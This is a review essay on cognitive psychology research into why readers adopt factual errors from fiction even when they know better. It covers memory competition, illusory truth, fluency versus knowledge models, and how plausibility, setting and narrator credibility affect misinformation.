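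Partial matching could explain why readers quickly reject false sentences in one line of research and often miss errors in the other, without assuming that they sometimes stop using their knowledge. A false sentence that openly contradicts common knowledge is easy to reject during validation, whereas a story error is usually close to the truth. Readers may check both in the same way but accept the story error because it matches what they know well enough. None of the work described here has shown this directly by testing both kinds of error in the same experiment.

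### Slowing down at an error and adopting it anyway

O'Brien and Cook's RI-Val model divides what happens at each sentence into three automatic processes: resonance, integration and validation. Frick, Kendeou and Schüler (2024), in *Knowledge revision processes during reading*, explain that during resonance, the words just read send a signal to long-term memory, which activates whatever overlaps with them. False or irrelevant material comes up as readily as the truth. A sentence that calls St. Petersburg the capital of Russia might bring up Moscow, but also the tsars and the Winter Palace.

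In the second process, integration, the reader connects the most active of these memories with the sentence and with the story so far. Validation then tests whether the connections make sense. If the memory of Moscow is active enough, the reader has to deal with a conflict. If memories of the tsars have displaced it, she connects St. Petersburg with imperial Russia, finds that the two fit well, and reads on. In the model, a reader also moves on once the text seems coherent enough, even if validation is unfinished.

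Most evidence for the model comes from reading times for short stories. In one that Frick and colleagues describe, Susan loves the old oak in her front yard, and a later sentence mentions that only a stump remained. Readers get through this sentence fastest if they already know that lightning struck the tree and that it had to come down. They are slowest if Susan has just talked her husband out of cutting it down. In a third version, she saves the tree from her husband, but a storm later destroys it. The storm explains the stump, but readers still take longer over the sentence than in the first version, and the delay can carry over into the next sentence.

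Many of the readers who slow down in the third version can say correctly that the tree is gone, so Frick and colleagues warn against treating a delay as proof that someone has failed to update her understanding. A delay at "St. Petersburg" doesn't prove that a reader has rejected the error, either. She may slow down and still accept it, because she blames the slight difficulty on the long sentence or decides that the author has probably looked it up and her own memory is wrong.

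Outdated information can also come back to mind without slowing readers down. Kendeou and colleagues, whose experiments Schüler and colleagues summarise, found that one sentence explaining why an earlier statement no longer held was enough to remove the delay. They then used a more sensitive measure, asking readers to verify a statement about the outdated information just before or just after the critical sentence. Readers responded faster after the critical sentence, which means that it had brought the outdated information back to mind. The difference disappeared only when the explanation was three sentences long.

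Schüler and colleagues used the same measure in 2026 with 322 readers in one experiment and 357 in another. In stories of this type, Terry decides to buy an oboe, changes her mind and buys a cello, and a later sentence mentions the cello. Readers again responded faster to statements about the outdated information after the later sentence than before it. This happened with or without a picture illustrating the new information, and in the second experiment even though the text also explained the change.

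In these stories, the text supplies the relevant facts, and knowledge that a reader has held for years may behave differently. Schüler and colleagues assume that the underlying processes are similar. If they are right, a reader can have the true and false versions active at once, connect both to the same topic, and keep both. Reading a wrong name does seem to strengthen its link to the topic. Kamas and colleagues report an unpublished experiment in which people gave the wrong name in 13.8% of later answers if an earlier question had contained it, and in 3.3% if that question had named nobody.

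## How a false claim becomes a later answer

A reader of the story has come across the fact that Moscow is the capital of Russia hundreds of times, in lessons, atlases and news reports, but she read the story's claim that it is St. Petersburg just once, a few minutes ago. When she reaches the test question, the words "capital" and "Russia" can remind her of either the fact or the false claim, because both contain those words.

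Which name comes to mind first depends on how strongly the question brings up each of them. Long use makes Moscow strong. St. Petersburg gains from recency, and gains more if the question closely resembles the sentence in the story. Many models of memory treat this competition as a ratio. If $f$ is the strength with which the question brings up the correct fact, and $e$ the strength with which it brings up the error, the chance that the error comes first is

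$$\frac{e}{f+e}$$

The strengths in this table are invented, and the calculation ignores blanks and other wrong answers.

| Situation | Moscow ($f$) | St. Petersburg ($e$) | Error comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral version | 8 | 0.4 | 5% |
| Misleading version | 8 | 3.4 | 30% |
| Misleading version, question worded like the story | 8 | 6.4 | 44% |
| Misleading version, memory of the story has faded | 8 | 1.4 | 15% |

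"Moscow" is equally strong in every row. After the misleading version, it is still more than twice as strong as "St. Petersburg", but "St. Petersburg" comes first 30% of the time. A reader can therefore know the capital as well as before and still get it wrong more often.

In this model, knowledge should partly protect readers from a story's errors. If the reader's knowledge had a strength of 2 instead of 8, the story would raise the error rate by 46 points (from 17% to 63%) instead of 25. *Creating illusions of knowledge*, however, found no protection. The model can match that finding if errors about familiar subjects leave stronger traces, perhaps because readers have more to connect them with, but this is an extra assumption.

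A story may affect answers even in people who remember little about reading it. In 2005, Marsh and colleagues gave stories to healthy younger and older adults and to people with very mild or mild dementia of the Alzheimer type, which typically impairs memory for recent events early on. Correct references to fairly well-known facts helped all the groups on a later general knowledge test. But a correct reference only has to strengthen existing knowledge. Learning an error requires forming a new connection, which probably depends more on a new memory of reading the story.

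### Why a quick answer feels like knowledge

The reader can still reject the first name that comes to mind, but on a test without books or a phone, she has little to judge it by except how easily it came. Kelley and Lindsay (1993), in *Remembering Mistaken for Knowing*, identify ease of retrieval as a basis for people's confidence in their answers to general knowledge questions. A reader mistakes remembering for knowing when an answer comes easily because she has just read it, and she takes that ease as a sign that she knows it.

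Relying on how easily an answer comes to mind is usually sensible. In their study of how people judge their own memories, Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz (1998) defend it as a rule of thumb, because an answer that comes quickly now will very often come quickly in future. Speed is therefore a good guide to what a person will remember, but not necessarily to what is true.

How quickly an answer comes to mind is also a guide to its truth, because people come across a true statement more often than any one false version of it. Marsh and Yang (2017), in *Believing Things That Are Not True*, attribute this argument to Unkelbach and give the example that most people have heard many times that the capital of the United States is Washington, and hardly ever that it is Nashville or El Paso. An error in a story makes speed misleading, because a single recent reading can bring a false answer to mind as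 fast as years of exposure would bring a true one.

The Psychonomic Society's *I know this guy. But wait, what was his name?* describes two experiments by Pansky and Goldsmith, the first of which used a multiple-choice test of 30 general knowledge questions. Participants' estimates of their accuracy seemed to depend on how easily an answer came compared with their earlier answers. A reader who has just struggled with several hard questions might therefore be especially sure of a name that comes easily because she saw it in a story ten minutes ago.

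Repeating an answer can also make people more confident in it, apart from any effect of ease. Fiechter and Kornell (2021) asked people 48 general knowledge questions either once or three times, without telling them the answers, and asked again after two minutes or 48 hours. Repeated questioning made people more confident but no more accurate, and only about a quarter of their answers were right. The analysis traced the growth in confidence to giving the same response again, and found no such role for fluency. The study examined growth over several tests, so ease may still matter the first time someone gives an answer. A reader who has written "St. Petersburg" once may therefore become surer of it by repeating it, without seeing the story again.

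### Feeling that one knew it all along

People can also be wrong about when they learned something. In the 2003 experiments by Marsh and colleagues, reading the stories strengthened participants' belief that they had known the answers beforehand, even when those answers were errors that people rarely gave unless they had read them.

When participants say they knew an answer before reading it in a story, they are often right if the answer is correct, since a person can know the largest ocean and also read about it. If the answer is an error, the error rate after a neutral version of the story shows roughly how many of these claims can be true. Suppose 5 in 100 answers contain the error after the neutral version and 30 in 100 after the misleading one. If participants say they already knew 15 of those 30 answers, about 10 of these claims are probably mistaken, because only about 5 answers would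 have contained the error without the misleading story. This estimate is rough, because someone can half believe an error for years without ever giving it as an answer.

Seeing a statement twice can produce the same feeling. *Illusions of knowledge due to mere repetition* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2024) reports four experiments with 773 people. Participants saw 25 trivia statements, then the same 25 mixed with 25 new ones, and said which they had known before the study. They were more likely to say they had known the repeated statements than the new ones.

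Kara-Yakoubian (2024) describes the experiments in *Does repeated information trick us into thinking we knew it all along?* The first used true statements, such as that a koala's pouch opens towards the rear, and repetition had its effect on both easy and hard ones. The second used only false statements, such as that golf was originally called mintonette, and participants were asked whether they had already known each one was false. They said yes slightly more often for repeated statements.

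That second result is hard to explain as a rise in belief, because someone who had come to believe the claim about golf would not say she had always known it was false. Repetition may instead have made the subject feel familiar, which participants took as a sign that they had whatever kind of knowledge the experimenters asked about.

In the last two experiments, participants who claimed to know a statement also had to say where they had learned it. They could choose a source, such as a book, the radio, television or the internet, or withdraw the claim by choosing "I did not know that after all". Few withdrew it, even when all the statements were false, apparently because most could think of a plausible source.

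Because the statements were trivia, many participants probably had no correct answer in memory to neglect. The experiments show that people can mistake recent information for old knowledge, but not how often this happens when they know the correct fact.

The wording of the instructions also affects how confused people seem. In six experiments with nearly 1,000 people, reported in *The Illusory-Knowledge Effect* (Begg, Robertson and colleagues, 1996), participants studied factual statements before a general knowledge test. Those told to write only the answers they would have recalled without studying wrote about 20% too many, while those told to write only the answers they had learned during the experiment tended to write the correct number.

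The first group's results suggest that people can't tell new knowledge from old, while the second group's suggest that they can do it very well. Begg and colleagues conclude that both are partly true. People have some of the information they need, but asking what they knew before distracts them from it. When asked what they have just learned, they can find strategies that make them accurate. The participants in the 2003 study may therefore have been less confused about where their answers came from than their claims of prior knowledge suggest.

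### Why remembering the source may not help

Errors about events are different because whether an answer is right can depend on its source. Suppose a woman sees a theft and later reads a report that wrongly mentions a hammer. If a lawyer asks what she saw the thief carrying, she can leave out the hammer simply because she remembers that it came from the report. Marsh and Yang cite a 1989 study by Lindsay and Johnson in which eyewitnesses were less suggestible when they had to identify the source of each piece of information.

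The capital of Russia doesn't depend on where a person learned it, and novelists usually get capital cities right. If a reader assumes that nine in ten of a story's background facts are accurate, remembering that the story named St. Petersburg as the capital gives her a reason to write it down. This is why participants in the 2003 study could knowingly use the stories to answer questions.

People can use a claim's source to judge whether it is true if they know that the source is always right or always wrong. Marsh and Yang describe experiments by Unkelbach and Stahl in which participants heard trivia statements in two voices, and the experimenters told them that one voice read only true statements and the other only false ones. Participants could use their memory of the voice to judge a statement. Readers of fiction can't rely on the source in this way, because the same narrator can make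 both true and false claims.

People may not think about where an idea came from, even when doing so would help. Marsh and Yang describe an experiment on unconscious plagiarism in which students suggested ways to improve their university and came back a week later. Some then marked each idea on a list as their own, someone else's or new, and they rarely claimed another person's idea. Others had to come up with ideas they had not given before, and they plagiarised much more.

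Both groups had waited a week, so a difference in forgetting is unlikely to explain this. The students who had to produce ideas had less reason to consider where each one came from. A reader taking a general knowledge test is in a similar position, since she has to produce a name and nobody asks where she got it.

### Whether readers notice the influence

A reader can correctly report that "St. Petersburg" appeared in a story and still believe she would have given that answer without reading it. To tell whether the story changed her answer, she would have to work out what she would have written otherwise. If "St. Petersburg" comes to mind quickly and seems right, she may never think of Moscow and so have no other answer to compare it with.

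Mattavelli, Béna and colleagues (2024) report in *People underestimate the influence of repetition on truth judgments* that people also underestimate how much repetition makes a statement seem true, and do so more for themselves than for others. Judging a statement true is different from giving an error as an answer, but a reader who thinks repetition mainly affects other people has little reason to be careful with her own answers.

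*Evaluative Mindsets and the Influence of False Information* (Salovich, 2022) cites a large body of research in which even obviously false statements affected people's later judgements. In a review of work on confidence, Rapp and Withall (2023) explain part of this effect by a mismatch between what people know and how confident they are of it, which can arise after only brief exposure to misinformation. Comparing readers' answers with those of people who read a neutral version is therefore a better way to find out whether a text misled them than asking them.

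### Whether the error replaces the fact

A reader who writes "St. Petersburg" may still remember the correct answer, Moscow, or the error may have weakened or erased that memory. If the memory is intact, a reminder should be enough to correct her, but if it is gone, she will have to learn the answer again.

Competition and partial erasure can produce the same answers on a single test, so those answers can't show which has happened. In the ratio model, St. Petersburg comes to mind first 30% of the time if Moscow keeps its strength of 8 and St. Petersburg rises to 3.4, but also if the story halves Moscow's strength to 4 and St. Petersburg rises only to 1.7.

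An experimenter can test whether a story added a rival answer or damaged readers' memory of the correct one by leaving the false answer off a multiple-choice question. Suppose the question offers Moscow, Kyiv and Minsk, but not St. Petersburg. Readers of the misleading version should choose Moscow as often as readers of the neutral one if the story only added a rival, and less often if it damaged their memory of Moscow. But even a faint memory may be enough to pick Moscow from three names, so this test could miss some of the damage. Asking readers for a second answer avoids giving them the name, though some will refuse to offer one if they are sure of the first. The experimenter can also test readers again later. If correct answers return as the story fades from memory, without anyone having corrected the readers, their knowledge of the fact must have survived.

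Research on the Moses illusion gives some support to the idea that correct knowledge survives exposure to a false claim. People who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark can often name Noah afterwards. But missing an error in a question is a smaller failure than giving that error as an answer.

*Memory and truth* reports five experiments that address overwriting more directly. People answered questions, then received true or false feedback to remember. When they had been wrong and received the right answer, they corrected the errors they had been surest of more readily than the others, a pattern known as hypercorrection. None of the experiments found this pattern when people had been right and received a false answer.

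Telling people whether they had been right and whether the feedback was true made the contrast only slightly clearer, so they seem to have had some sense of this already. True and false feedback had different effects, which suggests that memory doesn't simply keep the latest answer. But feedback comes right after a person's own answer, which makes the two easy to compare, while a story error usually appears in the middle of a sentence about something else. Readers may be less likely to keep a correct answer when nothing prompts them to recall it.

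## How repetition competes with knowledge

Someone who has read in a story that St. Petersburg is the capital of Russia may see the claim again in an article or hear it from a friend. This time she only has to decide whether the claim is true, not produce an answer. People are more likely to judge a statement true if they have seen it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect and have studied it since 1977.

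In the exposure phase of the usual experiment, participants read a series of statements, normally trivia, and rate how interesting each one is. In the test phase, they see the same statements mixed with new ones and judge each as true or false, or rate its truth on a scale from 1 to 6. Experimenters vary which statements are repeated from one participant to the next, so any difference in judgements between repeated and new statements must come from the earlier reading.

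In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some weak or null results went unpublished. After correcting for this, they found that repetition raised perceived truth by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, that would move an average statement above about 64% of new statements.

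We can learn little about knowledge neglect from this average, because researchers usually pick statements that participants are unlikely to know are true or false. Ye and colleagues compared studies on many features, such as the delay before the test and the wording of the instructions, but not on what participants knew.

### Repeating what people know to be false

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Fazio, Brashier, Payne and Marsh tested researchers' long-held assumption that repetition sways only people who don't know the answer. Under that assumption, reading twice that the Atlantic is the largest ocean should not sway someone who knows that it is the Pacific.

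In their first experiment, the researchers separated known from unknown facts using published norms and a knowledge check at the end, in which each participant chose between true and false versions of a fact. By either measure, repetition made statements seem truer even when participants knew better.

In the second experiment, participants answered only "true" or "false", which suits the mathematical models described below. *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models*, which reanalyses the data, reports that 39 participants judged 176 statements, half of them true and half of them likely to be known. An example of an unknown falsehood is that Billy the Kid's last name was Garrett.

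Later experiments with the same basic design show how large the effect can be for known facts. In three experiments, Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, tested 170, 208 and 240 German speakers. They classed statements as "known" or "unknown" by how accurately earlier participants had judged them. Accuracy was 89% for the known statements and 52% for the unknown ones, where guessing would give 50%. They also told some participants that few of the statements were true and others that most were. The table gives the percentage of false statements that participants judged true.

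| Experiment | Share of true statements announced | Known, new | Known, repeated | Unknown, new | Unknown, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 15.2 | 25.4 | 32.0 | 41.8 |
| 1 | 70% | 18.6 | 29.3 | 36.8 | 50.5 |
| 2 | 30% | 17.1 | 20.9 | 39.2 | 44.2 |
| 2 | 70% | 26.9 | 38.6 | 50.4 | 62.0 |
| 3 | 25% | 19.2 | 25.3 | 37.4 | 42.4 |
| 3 | 75% | 29.2 | 43.9 | 52.2 | 63.6 |

Participants believed far fewer of the known falsehoods overall, but one earlier reading increased belief in known and unknown falsehoods by almost the same amount. Averaged over the six groups, the increase was 9.5 points for known falsehoods and 9.4 for unknown ones. *Creating illusions of knowledge* found the same pattern for errors in stories.

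Some participants will not have known the "known" facts, but they are unlikely to account for the whole rise with repetition. Participants rated new falsehoods "true" 21% of the time when the facts were known and 41% when they were unknown. If every mistake about a known fact came from someone who didn't know it, such people must have made about half of the judgements about known facts. Repetition would then have had to raise their "true" ratings by about 19 percentage points, twice the rise for unknown facts.

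### Two models of the same judgement

The 2015 paper compared two models of how repetition could sway people who know better. Both use three probabilities. $F$ is the chance that a person relies on fluency, the ease with which she reads the statement, and so says "true". $K$ is the chance that she recalls the relevant knowledge and answers correctly. $G$ is the chance that she says "true" when she is guessing. The models differ in whether fluency or knowledge comes first.

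If fluency comes first, she consults her knowledge only when the statement's ease has not already settled the matter. The chance that she calls a repeated falsehood true is

$$F + (1-F)(1-K)G$$

If knowledge comes first, fluency matters only when she fails to find an answer in memory, and the chance is

$$(1-K)\,[F + (1-F)G]$$

For an illustration, take $F = 0.2$, $K = 0.8$ and $G = 0.5$, and suppose that fluency plays no part for new statements.

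| Statement | New | Repeated, knowledge first | Repeated, fluency first |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, judged true | 10% | 12% | 28% |
| True, judged true | 90% | 92% | 92% |

With these numbers, repetition adds 2 points to belief in a known falsehood if people consult their knowledge first and 18 points if they rely on fluency first. The gap widens the better a person knows the fact. As $K$ approaches 1, the increase in belief falls towards zero in the knowledge-first model but grows towards $F$, or 20 points, in the fluency-first model.

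True statements can't distinguish the models if the three values are the same in both. A person calls a true statement false only if she doesn't rely on fluency, doesn't draw on relevant knowledge and guesses wrong, and the order of those steps doesn't change the result.

The models also predict different effects of repetition on a person's judgement. With new statements, she says "true" to 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones, a gap of 80 points. If knowledge comes first, repetition makes her readier to say "true" but leaves the gap at 80, so she is no worse at telling truth from falsehood. If fluency comes first, the gap falls to 64, because she doesn't use what she knows on a fifth of the statements.

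In the second 2015 experiment, the fluency-first model fitted the answers well and the knowledge-first model did not. Fazio and her colleagues concluded that people sometimes rely on fluency even when they know enough to answer correctly, and called this knowledge neglect.

### The case for knowledge first

In *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, Shechter and Klauer (2025) argued that the comparison that the knowledge-first model lost was unfair, partly because the model's values for fluency ($F$) and guessing ($G$) can't be estimated separately. Both processes come into play only after knowledge has failed, and either can produce the answer "true", so many combinations of $F$ and $G$ fit the data equally well.

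Shechter and Klauer's more important objection is that the 2015 models gave $K$ the same value for true and false statements, as if recognising a truth and rejecting a falsehood were equally easy. They think rejecting a falsehood is harder. The sentence "a glider is an airplane without an engine" closely matches what a reader has stored about gliders, so it readily brings that memory to mind. "A helicopter is an airplane without an engine" overlaps less with the memory needed to reject it. Even a reader who retrieves that memory still has to notice that it contradicts the sentence.

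Shechter and Klauer let $K$ be lower for false statements and refitted both models to seven data sets from six papers, including the 2015 one. The two models then fitted about equally well. Schmidt and Heck made a similar change when they reanalysed the 2015 data, and the knowledge-first model fitted without difficulty. They estimated that participants used their knowledge on 68% of the known true statements and 26% of the known false ones, although the second figure could be anywhere from 5% to 48%.

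That makes the knowledge-first model viable again, but it doesn't show that knowledge protects people well. If the estimate is roughly right, participants failed to apply the correct fact to about three in four falsehoods that the norms classed as known. Some of them had never learned the fact, since the 2015 study counted a falsehood as "known" if as few as 60% of the norming group had answered correctly. But when a participant did know the fact, failing to recall it at the right moment is still knowledge neglect. The disagreement is then about whether fluency overrode the knowledge or influenced judgments only after participants failed to recall it.

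Shechter and Klauer extend the argument to the knowledge check, which showed participants the true version of each claim next to the false one. The check could therefore class a fact as known even if participants would have struggled to recall it from the false version alone, which is all they saw in the main task.

### New tests of the two models

Existing data couldn't distinguish between the models, so Shechter and Klauer designed an experiment around falsehoods that almost nobody would believe. Repetition should still make these more believable if fluency comes first, but should have little effect if knowledge does. The 198 English speakers they recruited online rated 60 statements for interest, then judged 120 as true or false. The statements were true, false but plausible, or false and plainly implausible.

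Repetition had a smaller effect on implausible falsehoods (0.17 standard deviations) than on plausible falsehoods (0.25) or true statements (0.37). Even this smallest effect was larger than chance would easily explain. The knowledge-first model fitted these results closely, with a misfit score of 0.5, where a correct model would average about 1. The fluency-first model scored 30, where a correct model would average about 2. It still fitted badly when Shechter and Klauer allowed fluency to work differently for implausible statements.

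The second experiment used the same statements but varied how easily people could recall the relevant fact. Before each judgement, 126 students in Freiburg read either a helpful cue, such as "Helicopters require fuel while gliders do not", or an irrelevant one. Helpful cues made the students much better at telling true statements from false ones, but didn't reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted better, with a score of 13 against 47 (lower is better).

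This second result supports the knowledge-first model less than the comparison suggests. If that model were correct, its score would have averaged about 2, so its score of 13 is also a poor fit. Repetition also had a larger effect on true statements than on false ones, and both models predict the opposite. The fluency-first model fit worse mainly because it predicts a larger difference in the wrong direction.

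Schmidt and Heck's three experiments, published a month later, don't settle the matter either. They told participants what share of the statements was true, which should change how people guess but not what they know, to test the models more strictly. In the first experiment, every version of the models fitted the data. In the other two, which paid participants for correct answers, the original knowledge-first model failed. The version with separate values of $K$ for true and false statements did better, though not well. The fluency-first model fitted the pooled answers from all three experiments. When Schmidt and Heck instead allowed for differences between participants, the revised knowledge-first model performed better in the first two experiments and the fluency-first model in the third.

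They also found a problem with both models. $F$ is supposed to measure the ease left over from an earlier reading, which shouldn't depend on how many of the statements are true. Yet in the second experiment, the fluency-first estimate of $F$ for repeated statements was 0.05 among people who expected 30% of the statements to be true and 0.22 among those who expected 70%. Perhaps people notice that a statement feels familiar and then decide how far to trust the feeling. If so, $F$ mixes fluency with something closer to a judgement about the source, and the question of whether "fluency" or "knowledge" comes first is less clear than it looks in the equations.

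The evidence that repetition affects people who know better is much stronger than the evidence for any explanation of why. The 2015 conclusion that fluency overrides available knowledge is one possible explanation, but a rival explanation fits the same data about as well.

### Why some falsehoods resist repetition

Implausible statements may gain little from repetition for a reason that neither model includes. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* describes an earlier proposal by Fazio and colleagues that repetition raises the underlying plausibility of every statement by the same amount. Because people can only answer "true" or "false", that increase changes many answers about a doubtful statement but few about an absurd one.

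Suppose that repetition moves every statement up by 0.3 standard deviations on a hidden scale of plausibility that follows a bell curve. Acceptance of a statement that 50% of people believe would rise to 62%, but acceptance of one that 5% believe would rise only to 9%. So a small effect on absurd claims doesn't necessarily mean that knowledge has blocked the effect of repetition.

In an earlier study, Béna and colleagues found that repetition affected the perceived truth of trivia about four times as much as that of conspiracy claims. People might handle the two differently, but participants also found the conspiracy claims less plausible to begin with. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, repeated the study with false statements matched for plausibility. For instance, they paired the claim that vaccines contain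 tiny mind-control devices with the claim that a hurricane is a cyclone over land, because people had rated the two almost equally unlikely.

Among 296 American adults, reading a claim once beforehand raised the average rating of conspiracy claims from 2.83 to 2.91 on a six-point scale, and that of trivia from 2.80 to 2.95. The planned analysis found no reliable difference between the two increases. A second, unplanned analysis found a slightly larger effect for trivia, and a third weakly favoured no difference. In any case, matching for plausibility removed most of the fourfold gap. The experiment didn't measure what participants knew, so it can't show whether someone who could refute a conspiracy theory is less affected by hearing it again.

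Strong convictions don't seem to block the effect. In Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024), *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, people who accepted climate science read claims typical of climate scientists and of sceptics, then rated the truth of these and new claims 15 minutes later. They rated the scientists' claims as truer overall. But a single earlier reading raised their ratings of the sceptics' claims by about half a point on a six-point scale, and the increase was not reliably smaller than for claims they agreed with. It appeared even in those most alarmed about the climate. However, people can be convinced of climate science without knowing the fact that refutes a particular claim, and in the first of the two experiments half of the sceptics' claims were true.

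### Judging accuracy at the first reading

When participants rate how interesting a statement is during the exposure phase, they have no reason to ask whether it is true. People reading a novel similarly follow the plot without checking background facts. Some researchers, including Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh in 2020, have therefore asked participants to judge accuracy the first time they see a statement.

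Ye and colleagues recommend encouraging people to evaluate claims when they first encounter them, which is one of the approaches that can reduce or remove the effect of repetition. What participants do during the exposure phase is one of the features that explained why results differ between studies. Explicitly marking a claim as false at that point can also remove the effect, but a label saying that fact-checkers dispute it has had little impact.

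Judging a claim's accuracy on first reading should help most when the reader already knows the relevant fact. Someone who asks whether the Atlantic is the largest ocean can remember that the Pacific is larger, and will have already rejected the claim when she sees it again. Asking whether Billy the Kid's surname was Garrett won't help if she never learned his surname, and she may even decide that "Garrett" sounds right.

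General encouragement to try harder appears to help less. In *The Role of Motivation and Prior Knowledge in the Illusory Truth Effect*, a cue meant to motivate participants made no difference, and repeated claims still seemed more accurate than new ones even when people had the relevant knowledge. Ye and colleagues likewise note that the effect persists when experimenters reward accurate answers. Readers who want to be right still have to think of checking a claim against what they know, and they have little reason to do so when the claim is familiar.

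## Which claims and which texts mislead readers most

An average suggestibility score hides large differences between individual facts and stories. Readers adopt some errors much more readily than others, and the same error can mislead them more in one text than in another. To find out why, researchers have changed one feature of a text at a time, such as how far an error is from the truth or who states it, and compared readers' later answers.

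### How close the error is to the truth

In a 2014 study, Hinze and colleagues put plausible and implausible errors into stories. Houts gives an example of each: the plausible error was that Lee Oswald assassinated Abraham Lincoln, and the implausible one was that Andrew Johnson, Lincoln's vice-president, did. Plausible errors made readers less able to give the right answer later (here, John Wilkes Booth), while implausible errors had a smaller effect. Houts adds that readers accepted the plausible errors almost as readily as the truth.

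Partial matching, the idea that people accept whatever fits their memory closely enough, predicts this result. Oswald also shot a president, so he fits much of what a reader remembers about Lincoln's death. Another false sentence from the same research used "narcolepsy" instead of "insomnia" for the inability to sleep, and both are sleep disorders.

Even without reading an error, people give plausible wrong answers more often than implausible ones, so raw error rates can exaggerate how much more harm plausible errors do. In one of Houts's stories, the biggest planet in the solar system is given as either Saturn or Pluto, and more people would probably answer Saturn than Pluto without having read the story.

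Plausibility could help an error get past readers either during reading or at the test. A reader may miss "Saturn" in the story because it is nearly right, or she may read both names equally uncritically and reject only "Pluto" when it comes to mind at the test. Final answers alone can't show which happens. *Plausibility matters*, a preregistered replication of Gilbert's experiment with invented Hopi definitions that also varied how plausible the statements were, suggests that the difference begins at reading. Contrary to Gilbert's theory, interrupted participants did not take the implausible statements as true, but seemed to treat them as false from the start.

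Guessing complicates this evidence, as it did Gilbert's. Ford and Nadarevic (2025), in *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity*, describe an earlier finding that people identified plausible statements correctly more often when the statements had been labeled true than when they had been labeled false. But someone who has forgotten a statement's label will probably guess "true" if it sounds plausible and "false" if it doesn't, whatever they believed when they first read it.

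Under either explanation, readers are least protected against the errors that are hardest to spot. A novelist or journalist who misremembers a fact is more likely to write something nearly right than something absurd, so published errors are probably more often like the Saturn example than the Pluto one.

### Where the story takes place

A story's setting might affect how critically people read it. In 1997, Prentice and colleagues had students read stories set either at their own school or at another one. The characters' conversations contained weak, unsupported claims, some plainly false. Students became more willing to accept the claims only when the story took place at the other school, perhaps because students reading about their own campus check whether its details are right and keep checking when a character talks about health or the law.

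The effect of the setting has not replicated well. Three exact replications by other researchers consistently found that the stories made students more accepting of the claims, but didn't find that a familiar school protected them. Knowing a campus well doesn't give readers the facts they need to judge a claim about, say, exercise and the heart, so it could help only by making them more critical in general.

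Readers seem somewhat less likely to adopt false claims from stories with fantasy settings than from realistic ones. In *Amazing Stories*, Horton, Rapp and colleagues (2014) placed correct, false and neutral information in realistic and unrealistic stories, then gave participants a general knowledge test. In two experiments, participants used less of the misinformation if it came from an unrealistic story. Braasch, Blair and Kreuz, in a conference poster, call this approach "mildly effective", so readers evidently still adopt some errors from unrealistic stories.

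Two explanations are that an unrealistic setting makes the false information less fluent, and that readers store what they learn from such a story separately from what they know about the real world. Gerrig and Prentice had already looked for separate storage in *The Representation of Fictional Information* (1991). In their first experiment, facts from short stories influenced readers' judgements about the real world. In their second, readers still kept the information partly separate, so Gerrig and Prentice proposed a hybrid, in which memory partly merges fictional information with real-world knowledge and partly keeps it apart. If a fantasy world strengthens the separation, a real city named in a story about dragons should come to mind less often when readers are asked an ordinary geography question.

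Readers may also recall the information as usual but then decide not to use it. In the undergraduate thesis *Witches, Warlocks, and...Fulgurites?*, Vaisarova (2014) reports some evidence that people evaluate what they retrieve according to the genre it came from, but could not identify exactly where fantasy and realistic fiction begin to differ. *Memory of Fictional Information* argues that remembering the source can't by itself explain how people separate fact from fiction.

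### Stories and lists

Fiction is reputed to influence readers without their noticing because they become absorbed in it, a state psychologists call transportation. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Problem of Evidence (2)*, Green and Brock found that more immersed readers changed their attitudes more, and that it made no difference whether the story was fiction. Gerrig and Rapp (2004) conclude in *Psychological Processes Underlying Literary Impact* that readers have to make a deliberate effort to reject what they read in a story. They call this effort the willing construction of disbelief.

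If absorption in a story also makes readers more likely to adopt incidental errors, a story should mislead them more than a dull list of the same errors. But absorbed readers follow characters and events, and may barely notice the name of an ocean that doesn't matter to the plot. In that case, the list should mislead them more.

Fazio, Dolan and Marsh tested these predictions in *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* (2015). They put misleading references either in a coherent story or in a list of sentences, matching the two texts in several respects. Participants rated the story as more engaging, but in both experiments they were more suggestible after reading the list.

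The researchers also had some participants fill in missing letters as they read, a task that directs attention to individual words. This made readers of the story more suggestible but made no difference for the list, probably because people already read unconnected sentences one at a time. Reading a text closely can therefore make its errors more harmful, because a reader who pays attention to "Atlantic" without noticing that it is wrong is more likely to remember it than one who hurries through the story.

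These results are compatible with Green and Brock's, because the two lines of research measure different things. A story about a murder can change a reader's views on violence through its events, and absorption makes those events more vivid. The name of an ocean is usually incidental to the story. Absorption might increase suggestibility more if the plot depended on the error, for instance if a sailor ran out of food because the Atlantic turned out to be wider than the Pacific.

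### Who tells the story

A narrator can give readers reasons to doubt what she says. Houghton and colleagues wrote a credible and a non-credible version of each narrator. In their first experiment, 72 students read one story with each kind of narrator. The narrator of "The Doctor Game", for example, was either a studious medical student with an excellent memory or a careless one who had barely paid attention at school.

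The other two experiments used a new story told by Wanda, who was either thoughtful and well informed or absent-minded and prone to leaving out or inventing details. Fifty-two students answered open questions after reading it, and another 105 judged statements true or false as quickly as they could. The table shows how often participants gave each response.

| Experiment | Version read | Response | Credible narrator | Non-credible narrator |
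|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neutral | Story error | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| 1 | Misleading | Story error | 40.6% | 32.3% |
| 1 | Misleading | Correct answer | 20.8% | 21.5% |
| 1 | Correct | Correct answer | 48.6% | 54.2% |
| 2 | Misleading | Story error | 53.4% | 39.4% |
| 2 | Misleading | Correct answer | 13.2% | 25.1% |
| 2 | Correct | Correct answer | 52.4% | 53.1% |
| 3 | Misleading | Judged the error true | 70.9% | 57.6% |
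| 3 | Correct | Judged the fact true | 90.4% | 88.0% |

Readers adopted fewer errors from the non-credible narrator in all three experiments, but they still adopted many. In the first experiment, her errors raised the rate of wrong answers by 27 percentage points over the neutral version, about a quarter less than the 36-point increase for the credible narrator.

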